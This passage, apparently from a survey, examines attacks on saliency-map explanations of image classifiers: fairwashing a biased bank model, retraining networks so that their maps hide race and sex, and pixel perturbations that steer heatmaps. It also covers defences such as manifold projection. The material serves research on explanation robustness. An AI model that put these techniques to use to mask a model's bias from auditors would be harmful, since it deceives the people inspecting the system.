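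Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. Integrated Gradients is less affected, since it collects gradients along a whole path, including points where the prediction is still uncertain. Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability and saw little difference in most of the maps. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) recommends nearly the opposite. In its tests, class activation maps did better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. The two recommendations are based on different criteria, because a method can score well on a given set of networks and still produce different explanations when someone adds a function to the logits.

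Explaining differences between logits avoids the vanishing gradients. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, do this with a class activation map whose cells add up exactly to the logit. Subtracting the map of a rival class $k$ from that of class $c$ gives a difference map. If $D_{ck}$ is the sum of its cells, then $D_{ck}=S_c-S_k$, and

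$$P_c=\frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-D_{ck}}}$$

Unlike a single logit's map, the difference maps therefore determine the probability. In the two-feature model, the difference at $(1,1)$ is 1, which gives the probability found earlier, $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. With 1,000 classes, one prediction has 999 difference maps. Their average is a single map that $g$ still doesn't affect, but that map alone doesn't determine the probability. Shrikumar and colleagues' correction to the last-layer weights removes $g$ in the same way.

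Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, keep the trained network for its predictions but draw the heatmap from a second set of outputs that they add. Each class has its own yes-or-no score in these outputs, so the classes no longer share a common term that can shift. To test the method, they kept only the highlighted parts of each picture and measured the average drop in the class's score. For class activation maps, the drop shrank from 44.2% to 13.9% on bird photographs with one network, but grew from 31.5% to 43.6% on car photographs with another. The heatmap also may not faithfully explain the prediction, since the two come from different outputs.

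All of these remedies protect against models with exactly equal probabilities, but an appendix by Srinivas and Fleuret shows that little of that protection remains when the probabilities differ slightly. Adding a small, high-frequency term $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$, but can change its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, a change too small to notice in any prediction can alter the gradient by 10.

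### Agreement on the data, freedom elsewhere

Suppose every input that ever occurs has $b=0$. The models $f_1=a$ and $f_2=a+5b$ then give equal outputs on all these inputs, so they score the same on any held-out test set. But their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$. Explaining a probability or a difference between logits doesn't remove this discrepancy, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ could themselves be logit differences. Implementation invariance doesn't apply because the models are different functions. They give 1 and 6 at $(1,1)$, an input that never occurs.

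*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an invented bank that discriminates against women. The bank's model adds 0.9 times gender (1 for men, −1 for women) to 0.1 times income (scaled from 0 to 1). The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 times income minus taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank can therefore add 1,000 times this difference to the model without changing any decision. The table shows the effect on a man with an income of 0.5.

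| Scores | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient, altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Gradient times input, original model | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, altered model | 0.9 | 200.05 | −200 |

Both sets of gradient-times-input scores add up to 0.95. On a bar chart of the altered scores, the bars for the two financial features would be much longer than the bar for gender, even though being a man rather than a woman still raises the output by 1.8 and income can raise it by at most 0.1.

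The altered model's gradient is correct. If an applicant's income rose and their taxes stayed the same, the model's output would rise sharply. But under the bank's fixed tax rate, taxes always change with income, so the map accurately describes behaviour that never occurs with real applicants.

Many researchers expect images to satisfy a constraint similar to $b=0$, though not one that can be written as such a simple equation. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic pictures fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible images. If an image has $D$ pixel values, the manifold has a much smaller dimension $d$, roughly the number of independent ways a realistic picture can change slightly and stay realistic.

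Anders and colleagues proved that, for any classifier $f$ with bounded gradients and any choice of target maps $h$, there is another classifier $\tilde f$ that gives the same output as $f$ everywhere on the manifold and satisfies

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial x_i}-h_i\right)^2\le\frac dD$$

at every point on it, once the scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The outputs on the manifold fix the slope in the $d$ directions that run along it. They say nothing about the other $D-d$ directions, where the slopes can match the target exactly. In the example with $b=0$, the slope along $a$ must be 1, while the slope along $b$ could be 5 or anything else. Most of the work in the proof goes into showing that one smooth function can have all the chosen slopes at once, even when the manifold is curved.

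For Fashion-MNIST, a set of 784-pixel clothing pictures, the researchers described the manifold at each picture with 30 directions. The resulting bound of about 0.04 is looser than it sounds, because a blank map would also meet it if the target map scored 0.5 on a tenth of the pixels and zero elsewhere. The construction behind the theorem is more impressive than the bound, since it controls every direction that leads off the manifold.

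The theorem also covers gradient times input and the basic LRP rule, but the manipulator may have to shift the data first. These methods give a score of zero to any feature that is zero throughout the data, whatever its gradient. If all the data have $b=1$ instead, the models $a$ and $a+5(b-1)$ make the same predictions on the data, but at $(1,1)$ gradient times input gives $(1,0)$ for the first and $(1,5)$ for the second.

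Integrated Gradients also gives these two maps if the baseline is $(0,0)$. From the baseline $(0,1)$, which satisfies the same rule as the data, it gives $(1,0)$ for both models because the path stays on the data manifold. It is hard to keep the path there with photographs. Even a path between two real photographs usually leaves the manifold, since its midpoint is a double exposure.

The theorem proves that the other classifier exists but doesn't provide one. Anders and colleagues therefore altered networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) so that their saliency maps would resemble a picture of the number 42. On test images not used in the alteration, the maps closely resembled the 42, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. A single altered network was enough to change the maps from the gradient, gradient times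 input and Integrated Gradients together.

The paper reports an accuracy change of about 0.2%. That fits the results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the largest loss was 0.24 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy fell from 92.47% to between 91.53% and 92.08%, a loss of 0.4 to 0.9 points. The altered networks thus came close to the perfect agreement in the theorem but did not reach it.

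### Projecting the explanation onto the data

The remedy that Anders and colleagues propose is to discard the part of the map that points off the manifold. At an input $x$, let $q_1,\dots,q_d$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions along the manifold. The projected gradient is

$$\hat h(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}q_j\,\big(q_j^{T}\,\nabla f(x)\big)$$

Two models that agree on the manifold have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical. If all the data have $b=0$, the projection keeps only the first entry, and the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ both become $(1,0)$. In the bank example, the projected gradients of the original and altered models are both about $(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.03)$, and gender again ranks highest.

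For real images, the researchers had to estimate which directions run along the manifold. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fitted a flat surface to each picture and its nearest neighbours in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbours were too different from one another, so they used autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and rebuild it. Small changes to the code show how a picture can vary realistically. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expected much larger collections such as ImageNet to be difficult and require a lot of computation.

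After projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked much alike, which suggests that most of the manipulation had taken place off the manifold. The projected maps were also less noisy. The researchers then tried to manipulate the projected maps directly and had far less success, even when they gave the target map more weight. The projected maps can still be manipulated somewhat, as one would expect when the estimated directions are only approximate and the outputs can change a little.

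The bank example also shows two drawbacks of projection. The original model doesn't use taxes, but its projected map, like conditional SHAP values, assigns them a score (0.03) because taxes always move with income. The result of projection also depends on units, because two directions that are perpendicular in one set of units may not be in another. If the bank records taxes in units a tenth the size, the projected gradient of the original model becomes roughly $(0.90,\,0.006,\,0.024)$, and taxes score higher than income. Projection therefore protects against a changed model but not against the recodings that affine scale invariance is meant to cover.

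Some later work suggests that this freedom also affects ordinary networks that nobody has tampered with. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proved that, when the noise added to an input is tiny, the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold equals the share of the output's squared change that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. For $f_2=a+5b$, both shares are 25/26, or about 96%. A gradient therefore lies along the manifold exactly when the model is insensitive to changes that lead off it.

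In tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary networks reacted more strongly to random changes off the manifold than to changes of the same size along it. Networks trained to resist small input changes showed the reverse, up to a point, and their gradients looked more like real image structure. This gives a second explanation of why some maps look sensible, one that doesn't depend on treating the logits as a density. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) had proposed that maps are more structured and explanatory the closer they lie to the manifold's directions. But a map along the manifold can look better because it resembles a realistic change to a picture, so its appearance doesn't show that it is faithful.

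### Manipulated networks on ImageNet

The work on manifolds built on an experiment in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019). Heo, Joo and Moon retrained three standard ImageNet networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) so that their saliency maps would change while their accuracy stayed about the same. They targeted LRP and Grad-CAM, and used the plain gradient mainly to see whether a manipulation would also change the maps from a method they hadn't targeted.

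The altered networks were meant to produce misleading heatmaps. Some had to highlight the frame of every picture, some had to give low scores to the pixels that had mattered most, and some had to move the heatmap's centre. The researchers set a success threshold for each aim and applied it to 10,000 validation pictures that hadn't been used in the retraining.

| Aim | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
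|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Lower the top scores | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Lower the top scores | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Move the centre | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Move the centre | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |

A more ambitious manipulation swapped the explanations of two classes. In composite pictures of an African elephant and a fire truck, the map for "elephant" was supposed to highlight the truck, and the map for "fire truck" the elephant. When the manipulation targeted LRP, it succeeded on about 95% of 200 test pictures for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121. When it targeted Grad-CAM, it worked well only on ResNet50, with success rates of 76% for the elephant and 87.5% for the truck.

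Manipulations aimed at one method often affected another. When Heo and colleagues moved the centre of the LRP maps, the Grad-CAM maps also counted as fooled in 50 to 67% of cases. Manipulations aimed at Grad-CAM usually had a weaker effect on LRP. Some transfer is natural because all three methods rely on gradients in some way. SmoothGrad, which averages many gradients, was much harder to fool, and a visually convincing manipulation reduced top-five accuracy by about 10%.

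Heo and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy as around 2% for the network's first guess and 1% for its top five guesses, but their detailed results vary more. The drop in first-guess accuracy ranged from 0.2 percentage points, when they swapped Grad-CAM explanations in ResNet50, to 3.1 points (76.1% to 73.0%), when they made that network's LRP maps highlight the frame. Top-five accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points. Someone with access to the original network might notice the larger losses, but an outside inspector usually sees only the finished model.

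Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than equal predictions, because two networks can each be right 75% of the time and be wrong about different pictures. Anders and colleagues held the outputs nearly constant, whereas Heo and colleagues aimed only to keep the networks accurate. The networks altered by Heo and colleagues could therefore have started to rely on different parts of the picture, in which case a different saliency map would be correct.

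One experiment tested whether manipulating a network's saliency maps had also changed which pixels the network relied on. It used a DenseNet121 altered so that its Grad-CAM maps gave lower scores to the pixels that had ranked highest. Destroying pixels in the order given by the original map hurt the original and altered networks almost equally. Using the manipulated map's order did less damage to either network than a random order. So the altered network still relied on much the same pixels as before, but its new map no longer highlighted them. Deleting pixels creates unnatural pictures, which limits any test of this kind, but here both networks received the same pictures and responded similarly. The test covered only one network and one type of manipulation.

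Heo and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, and LRP gave race and sex high scores. After they manipulated the network, those two scores fell to nearly zero, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Other researchers have hidden a model's bias from LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, and the model can behave differently on those than on real people's data.

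It isn't clear how much of the change in such networks comes from a term shared by all the logits and how much from other freedom in the model. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) provide some evidence in *DiffGradCAM*. They retrained four ImageNet networks to highlight the edges of every picture, then compared ordinary Grad-CAM with a version that explains the class's logit minus the average of its rivals' logits. The two versions gave almost identical heatmaps on untouched networks. The table shows how far each version's heatmaps moved after the manipulation, as a mean squared difference between maps scaled from 0 to 1.

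| Network | Grad-CAM on the logit | Grad-CAM on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.057 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.255 | 0.040 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.115 |

Subtracting the rival logits removes anything that all the logits share, so the large reductions in the first three networks suggest that the retraining worked mostly through a shared term. The subtraction didn't help in ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the manipulation there must have also changed the differences between logits, and explaining those differences can't undo that change.

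## How far can a barely visible change to the input alter the explanation?

The function $f(a,b)=\max(a,b)$ outputs the larger of its two features. At $(1.00,\,0.99)$ the output is 1.00 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, so $a$ gets all the importance. If $b$ rises by 0.02, the output rises by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes $(0,1)$ and $b$ gets all the importance. Each gradient is correct at its own input, and neither the model nor the encoding of the data has changed.

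Every ReLU network has borders like the line $a=b$. Sarpong and Commey explain that the output of such a network is piecewise linear, while its gradient is piecewise constant. The gradient therefore jumps at the border between pieces, although the output stays continuous. The table shows how other methods respond to the same small step.

| Method | At $(1.00,\,0.99)$ | At $(1.00,\,1.01)$ |
|---|---|---|
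| Gradient | $(1,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1)$ |
| Gradient times input | $(1.00,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1.01)$ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $(0,\,0)$ | $(1.00,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1.01)$ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $(0,\,0.5)$ | $(0.02,\,0.48)$ | $(0,\,0.51)$ |
| Baseline Shapley, baseline $(0,\,0)$ | $(0.505,\,0.495)$ | $(0.50,\,0.51)$ |

The straight path from the baseline $(0,0)$ to either input stays on one side of the line $a=b$, so Integrated Gradients flips along with the gradient. Both paths from $(0,\,0.5)$ run almost entirely through the region where $b$ is larger, so the scores hardly change. Baseline Shapley is steady here because it uses only the model's outputs, none of which changes abruptly. It may be less steady in a large network, because an attacker has to preserve only the output for the complete input and can change the outputs for partial inputs, which Baseline Shapley also uses.

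The plain gradient of a fixed ReLU network can change only by a bounded amount, because the network has finitely many linear pieces and so finitely many gradients. Sarpong and Commey's further claim that an attacker can make the change in a map arbitrarily large is therefore too strong for this case. We need experiments to find how much the map can change near a real photograph.

### Searching for the worst small change

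Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, treated the search as an optimisation problem. Their paper appeared in the same year as the constant-shift experiment, and AAAI, a large AI conference, published it in 2019. For a picture $x$ with the map $I(x)$, they looked for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{ and the same predicted class}$$

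Here $D$ measures how different the two maps are, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value can change. The researchers took the absolute value of each score and divided it by the sum of those values, so that making a whole map brighter or darker wouldn't count as a change.

$D$ has three forms, each for a different attacker goal. The top-k attack lowers the share of importance in the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest. The centre-of-mass attack moves the map's average pixel position, weighted by score, as far as possible. The targeted attack raises the share of importance in a region the attacker chooses.

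All three attacks take 300 small steps. Each step computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the picture, moves every pixel value by 0.5 in the direction that increases $D$, and cuts back any change larger than $\epsilon$. The attack then keeps the version with the largest $D$ that still has the original label.

ReLUs get in the way of this procedure. Since the map is constant within each linear piece, its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the steps on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. Softplus is a smooth curve that follows ReLU closely but rounds off its corner:

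$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper. The researchers then tested the finished images on the original ReLU network, and the attacks still worked.

The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. The researchers attacked the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference picture. No label changed, and the network's confidence stayed about the same. In one photograph, correctly classified as a trailer truck, a perturbation of size 8, about 3% of the usual pixel range of 0 to 255, moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. The evidence for this targeted attack consists of individual examples, because each picture needs its own target region and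 an average would mean little.

Random noise alone had a large effect on one measure. When the researchers randomly added 8 to or subtracted 8 from each pixel, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. If the images were 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for such networks, two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000, so the noisy maps were still clearly related to the originals.

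The overlap figure also exaggerates how much damage a person would see from noise. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues report that noise rearranged small pockets of the map but left its overall shape largely unchanged. Of their three measures, the distance the centre of mass moved agreed best with how different two maps looked. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks did about equally well on overlap and rank correlation, and far better than noise, but the centre-of-mass attack clearly caused the most visible change.

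Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to alter on all three measures. A likely reason is that it averages gradients over the whole path from the baseline. A quarter of the way along, only a quarter of the perturbation is present, and the attacker has to change the gradient's direction at many such points at once. This protection can fail completely when the perturbation moves the whole path across a border, as it does for the max function with the baseline $(0,0)$.

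The researchers also attacked influence functions, which score training examples instead of pixels. These estimate how much the loss on a test picture would change if a given training picture counted for more. The network, whose last layer was trained on 1,000 pictures, distinguished roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy. A single perturbation step of size 8 on the test picture, aimed at the three most influential training pictures, left only two of the original top five in place on average. The influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. The network classified one sunflower more confidently after the perturbation, but the training pictures ranked as most influential changed from yellow flowers to pink and red roses. Random noise of about size 10 had much less effect, leaving the rank correlation at 0.8.

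### Why do more pixels make it worse?

Ghorbani and colleagues traced the effect to the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. It measures how the gradient changes as the input moves. For a small perturbation,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta$$

A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map can't change. The next simplest model applies a curved function $g$ to a weighted sum, $f(x)=g(w^{T}x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w^{T}x)\,w$, and the perturbation changes each feature's score by the fraction

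$$\frac{g''(w^{T}x)}{g'(w^{T}x)}\;w^{T}\delta$$

An attacker who may change each feature by up to $\epsilon$ maximizes $w^{T}\delta$ by changing every feature by the full $\epsilon$, with the same sign as its weight. $w^{T}\delta$ is then $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $\epsilon\sqrt d$ if $w$ has length 1 and $d$ equal entries. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the terms mostly cancel, and $w^{T}\delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$ in size, however many features there are.

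A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a coordinated perturbation is about 388 times as effective as a random one of the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. Each pixel changes imperceptibly in both cases, but the larger image gives the attacker more changes to add up.

The growth with $\sqrt d$ depends on how the data are scaled. The argument works if pixels keep their range as $d$ grows, as they normally do, and $w^{T}x$ stays moderate because most pictures aren't aligned with $w$. Ghorbani and colleagues, however, treat $g'$ and $g''$ as independent of $d$ partly because preprocessing gives pictures a fixed norm. If the norm stayed fixed as $d$ grew, pixel values would shrink, and so would a perturbation of the same relative size, which would cancel the $\sqrt d$.

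Their simple model also doesn't reproduce the effect it is meant to explain. The fraction above is the same for every feature, so all the scores grow or shrink together. Dividing them by their total therefore gives the same map as before. The researchers themselves point out that the direction that changes the scores fastest also changes the prediction fastest.

With a second layer, the direction that changes the output fastest can differ from the one that changes the gradient fastest. Suppose the model is a weighted sum of hidden neurons, $f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,g(w_j^{T}x)$, whose weight vectors $w_j$ are perpendicular to one another. The output changes fastest along the gradient, which is a weighted sum of all the $w_j$. The gradient changes fastest along just one $w_j$, that of the neuron with the strongest combination of weight and curvature. Changing one neuron's contribution to the gradient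 changes the sum, and so the ranking of the pixels. The researchers measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and concluded that the direction in which an explanation is most vulnerable can be perpendicular to the one in which the prediction is most vulnerable.

The attacks on CIFAR-10 were less effective than those on ImageNet, as the argument from dimension predicts. But the two data sets also had different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Part of the gap in overlap also comes from how it was measured. The researchers compared the top 100 of 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-10, so two unrelated maps would share about 10% of them, five times the share expected on ImageNet.

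### Making a picture produce a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the target score for every pixel in the map. They describe the earlier attacks as untargeted, which is slightly unfair because one targeted a chosen region, the cloud above the truck, but choosing a region is much less demanding than choosing every pixel's score. In their opening example, the heatmap of a perturbed photograph consists of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

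For a target map $h^t$, they searched for a picture $\tilde x$ that minimises

$$\big\|h(\tilde x)-h^t\big\|^2+\gamma\,\big\|g(\tilde x)-g(x)\big\|^2$$

where $h$ is the explanation method and $g$ gives the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second, with weight $\gamma$, keeps every output near its original value, a stricter demand than keeping the label. The search starts from the original picture and proceeds by gradient descent, again on a softplus copy of the network, which the researchers made gradually sharper as the search went on.

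The targets in the main experiment were the explanation maps of other photographs. For example, the researchers perturbed a picture of a dog until its explanation looked like the explanation for a cat. They did this for 100 pictures with each of six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, LRP and PatternAttribution. The network was VGG-16, trained on ImageNet. Every picture kept its label, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001 for each method. The maps closely resembled their targets on three similarity measures, and the pictures closely resembled the originals.

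The gradient attack worked about as well on three other networks, ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. The researchers also manipulated LRP maps on CIFAR-10 and print two examples. They judged by eye that the perturbations were hardly perceptible, and published all the pictures so that others could check. A test with people who didn't know which pictures had been altered would have been stronger evidence.

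### The gradient as a direction on a curved surface

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the results with geometry. With two features, the inputs at which the network produces a given output value $c$ form a line, like a contour line on a map. With more features, they form a surface. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface because the output doesn't change along it. An attacker who must preserve the output can only move along the surface, so the explanation can change direction only as fast as the surface bends.

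The contour $\max(a,b)=1.00$ is a right-angled corner. It follows the line $a=1$ up to $(1,1)$, then turns left along $b=1$. The path along it from $(1.00,\,0.99)$ to $(0.99,\,1.00)$ goes up 0.01 and then left 0.01. The output stays at exactly 1.00 along this path, while the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

The theorem in the paper concerns networks with softplus, where surfaces have tight bends instead of corners. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at $p$ divided by its length, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output,

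$$\big\|n(p)-n(p_0)\big\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface near $p$, $d(p,p_0)$ is the length of the shortest route along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

The proof has four steps.

1. The slope of softplus never exceeds 1, and its second derivative never exceeds a quarter of $\beta$. Differentiating the whole network twice therefore gives a Hessian no larger than $\beta$ times a constant built from the weights of all the layers.
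2. The curvature of the surface in any direction along it equals the Hessian in that direction divided by the length of the gradient, apart from the sign.
3. If the gradient is never shorter than some positive number near $p$, the curvature can't exceed $\beta C$. (Where the gradient is almost zero, a tiny change can point it anywhere.)
4. Walk from $p_0$ to $p$ along the shortest route. Each small stretch turns the unit gradient by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times the length of the stretch, and adding up the stretches gives the bound.

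The second step shows how this analysis improves on the simple model $g(w^{T}x)$. That model's surfaces of equal output are flat, since $w^{T}x$ is constant on each of them. Its Hessian can be large, but only in the direction that changes the output. Only the part of the Hessian that acts along the surface matters to an attacker, and that part is zero.

A softplus version of the max function makes the bound concrete. Since $\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, replacing the ReLU gives

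$$f_\beta(a,b)=\frac1\beta\log\big(e^{\beta a}+e^{\beta b}\big)$$

This function has the same output at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$, and its curvature is strongest at $a=b$, where it is about $0.71\beta$. The last two columns compare the actual change in the unit gradient with the first bound in the theorem.

| $\beta$ | Gradient at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ | Gradient at $(0.99,\,1.00)$ | Change | Bound |
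|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $(1.00,\,0.00)$ | $(0.00,\,1.00)$ | 1.41 | 13 |
| 100 | $(0.73,\,0.27)$ | $(0.27,\,0.73)$ | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 10 | $(0.52,\,0.48)$ | $(0.48,\,0.52)$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | $(0.50,\,0.50)$ | $(0.50,\,0.50)$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bound is almost exact for gentle bends but uninformative for sharp ones, where it exceeds 2, the most that two vectors of length 1 can differ. It grows without limit as $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues use this dependence on $\beta$ to build a defence that smooths the explanation.

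An upper bound can show that a network with low curvature isn't vulnerable, but it can't show that real networks are. The evidence that trained networks have high curvature comes from the attacks. The constant $C$ multiplies the sizes of the weights in every layer, so for a deep network it is likely to be far above the true curvature. Ghorbani and colleagues derived a similar limit on how quickly a gradient can change and warned that such limits are rarely tight in practice. The theorem also covers only the gradient. The attacks on LRP, Guided Backprop and PatternAttribution suggest that something similar holds for those methods, but the paper doesn't prove it.

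### A different weakness from the 2017 shift

In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) group the 2017 constant shift with these attacks, as cases where someone changes only the data. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the shift also requires changing the network, whereas their own attack changes only a single image.

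The maps also change for different reasons. A constant shift in the input leaves the gradient unchanged, and shifting the baseline with the data restores the Integrated Gradients map. Perturbing a single image changes the direction of the gradient itself, and no choice of units, zero point or baseline can undo that.

The plain gradient, Guided Backprop and PatternAttribution all passed the 2017 test, but Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated all three, so passing it doesn't protect a method from manipulation. The axioms don't prevent it either. Integrated Gradients' scores add up to the right total for both the original picture and the perturbed one, as completeness requires, and the two totals are nearly equal. Implementation invariance compares two networks on one input, so it doesn't constrain how one network's explanations differ between two inputs.

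The changes that Ghorbani and colleagues made were about a tenth as large as the shifts that put a cat in the explanation of a digit. They also require less access to the system. An attacker could make them just by submitting pictures, but would need to know the network's weights to compute them.

### An attack without access to the weights

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, attack explanations without access to the model's weights. Their attacker sees only the model's predictions and explanations, and needs a single step instead of hundreds. They present this as a break with earlier attacks, although Baniecki and Biecek had already listed two that work without the weights. Those two use genetic algorithms, which improve a perturbation over many rounds of trial and selection.

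The attack borrows from another picture. Suppose the model labels a photograph "dog" and considers "cat" the next most likely class. The attacker takes the picture that the model most confidently calls a cat, computes its explanation, and selects the colour values with the highest positive scores. Then the attacker blends those values, and no others, into the dog picture at the same positions:

$$\tilde x_i=(1-\alpha)\,x_i+\alpha\,\bar x_i$$

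Here $\bar x$ is the cat picture and $\alpha$ is the strength of the blend. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, so the attacker relies on a small $\alpha$ to preserve it.

Pesce and colleagues tested ImageNet pictures on two networks, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to let every patch draw information from all the others. The table gives results for $\alpha=0.06$ and the top 10% of positively scored values, with Gaussian noise for comparison. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. The change in a map is the sum of the absolute differences, as a percentage of the original map's total.

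| Method and network | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ResNet-18 | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Gradient, ViT-B16 | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, ResNet-18 | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, ViT-B16 | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

On the transformer, the attack changed the maps about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, its advantage was small and sometimes absent. With DeepLIFT SHAP, when the attacker blended in only the top 1% or 5% of values, noise changed the ResNet-18 maps more than the attack did at every strength from 0.03 to 0.15. Noise also left the pictures more similar to the originals. The claim that the method significantly outperforms noise is therefore fair for the transformer but doubtful for ResNet-18.

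These percentages don't measure how misleading the new maps are. If every score in a map doubled, the change would be 100%, but the pixel ranking and the rescaled heatmap would stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this problem by holding each map's total constant. The attack also isn't designed to produce a particular map, so an attacker can use it to disturb an explanation but not to choose the replacement.

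### Are transformers more fragile?

Information travels differently through transformers than through the networks in the 2017 and 2019 experiments, so results for SqueezeNet or VGG-16 may not apply to them. The ViT-B16 results suggest that explanations for transformers could be less stable. Pesce and colleagues note that ViT-B16's predictions were more stable under noise than ResNet-18's, so stable predictions don't guarantee stable explanations.

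Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One of their measures, Max-Sensitivity, is how much a map changes under small random changes to the picture, so a lower value means a steadier map. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and the other three networks in the table are transformers. ViT-B/16 lets all patches exchange information directly, Swin-B limits the exchange to local windows, and PVT-v2 compresses the picture before the exchange. RISE, in the last row, hides random parts of a picture and records how the output responds.

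| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The gradient was much less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, but only slightly less stable on PVT-v2. Grad-CAM was unstable on ViT-B/16 but more stable on Swin-B and PVT-v2 than on ResNet-50. RISE was more stable on all three transformers. Stability therefore depends on both the type of transformer and the method, so transformers can't simply be called fragile. These figures are averages from a single run, and a few extreme images dominate some of them. Because the changes were random, the figures can't show much about how far a deliberate attack could alter an explanation.

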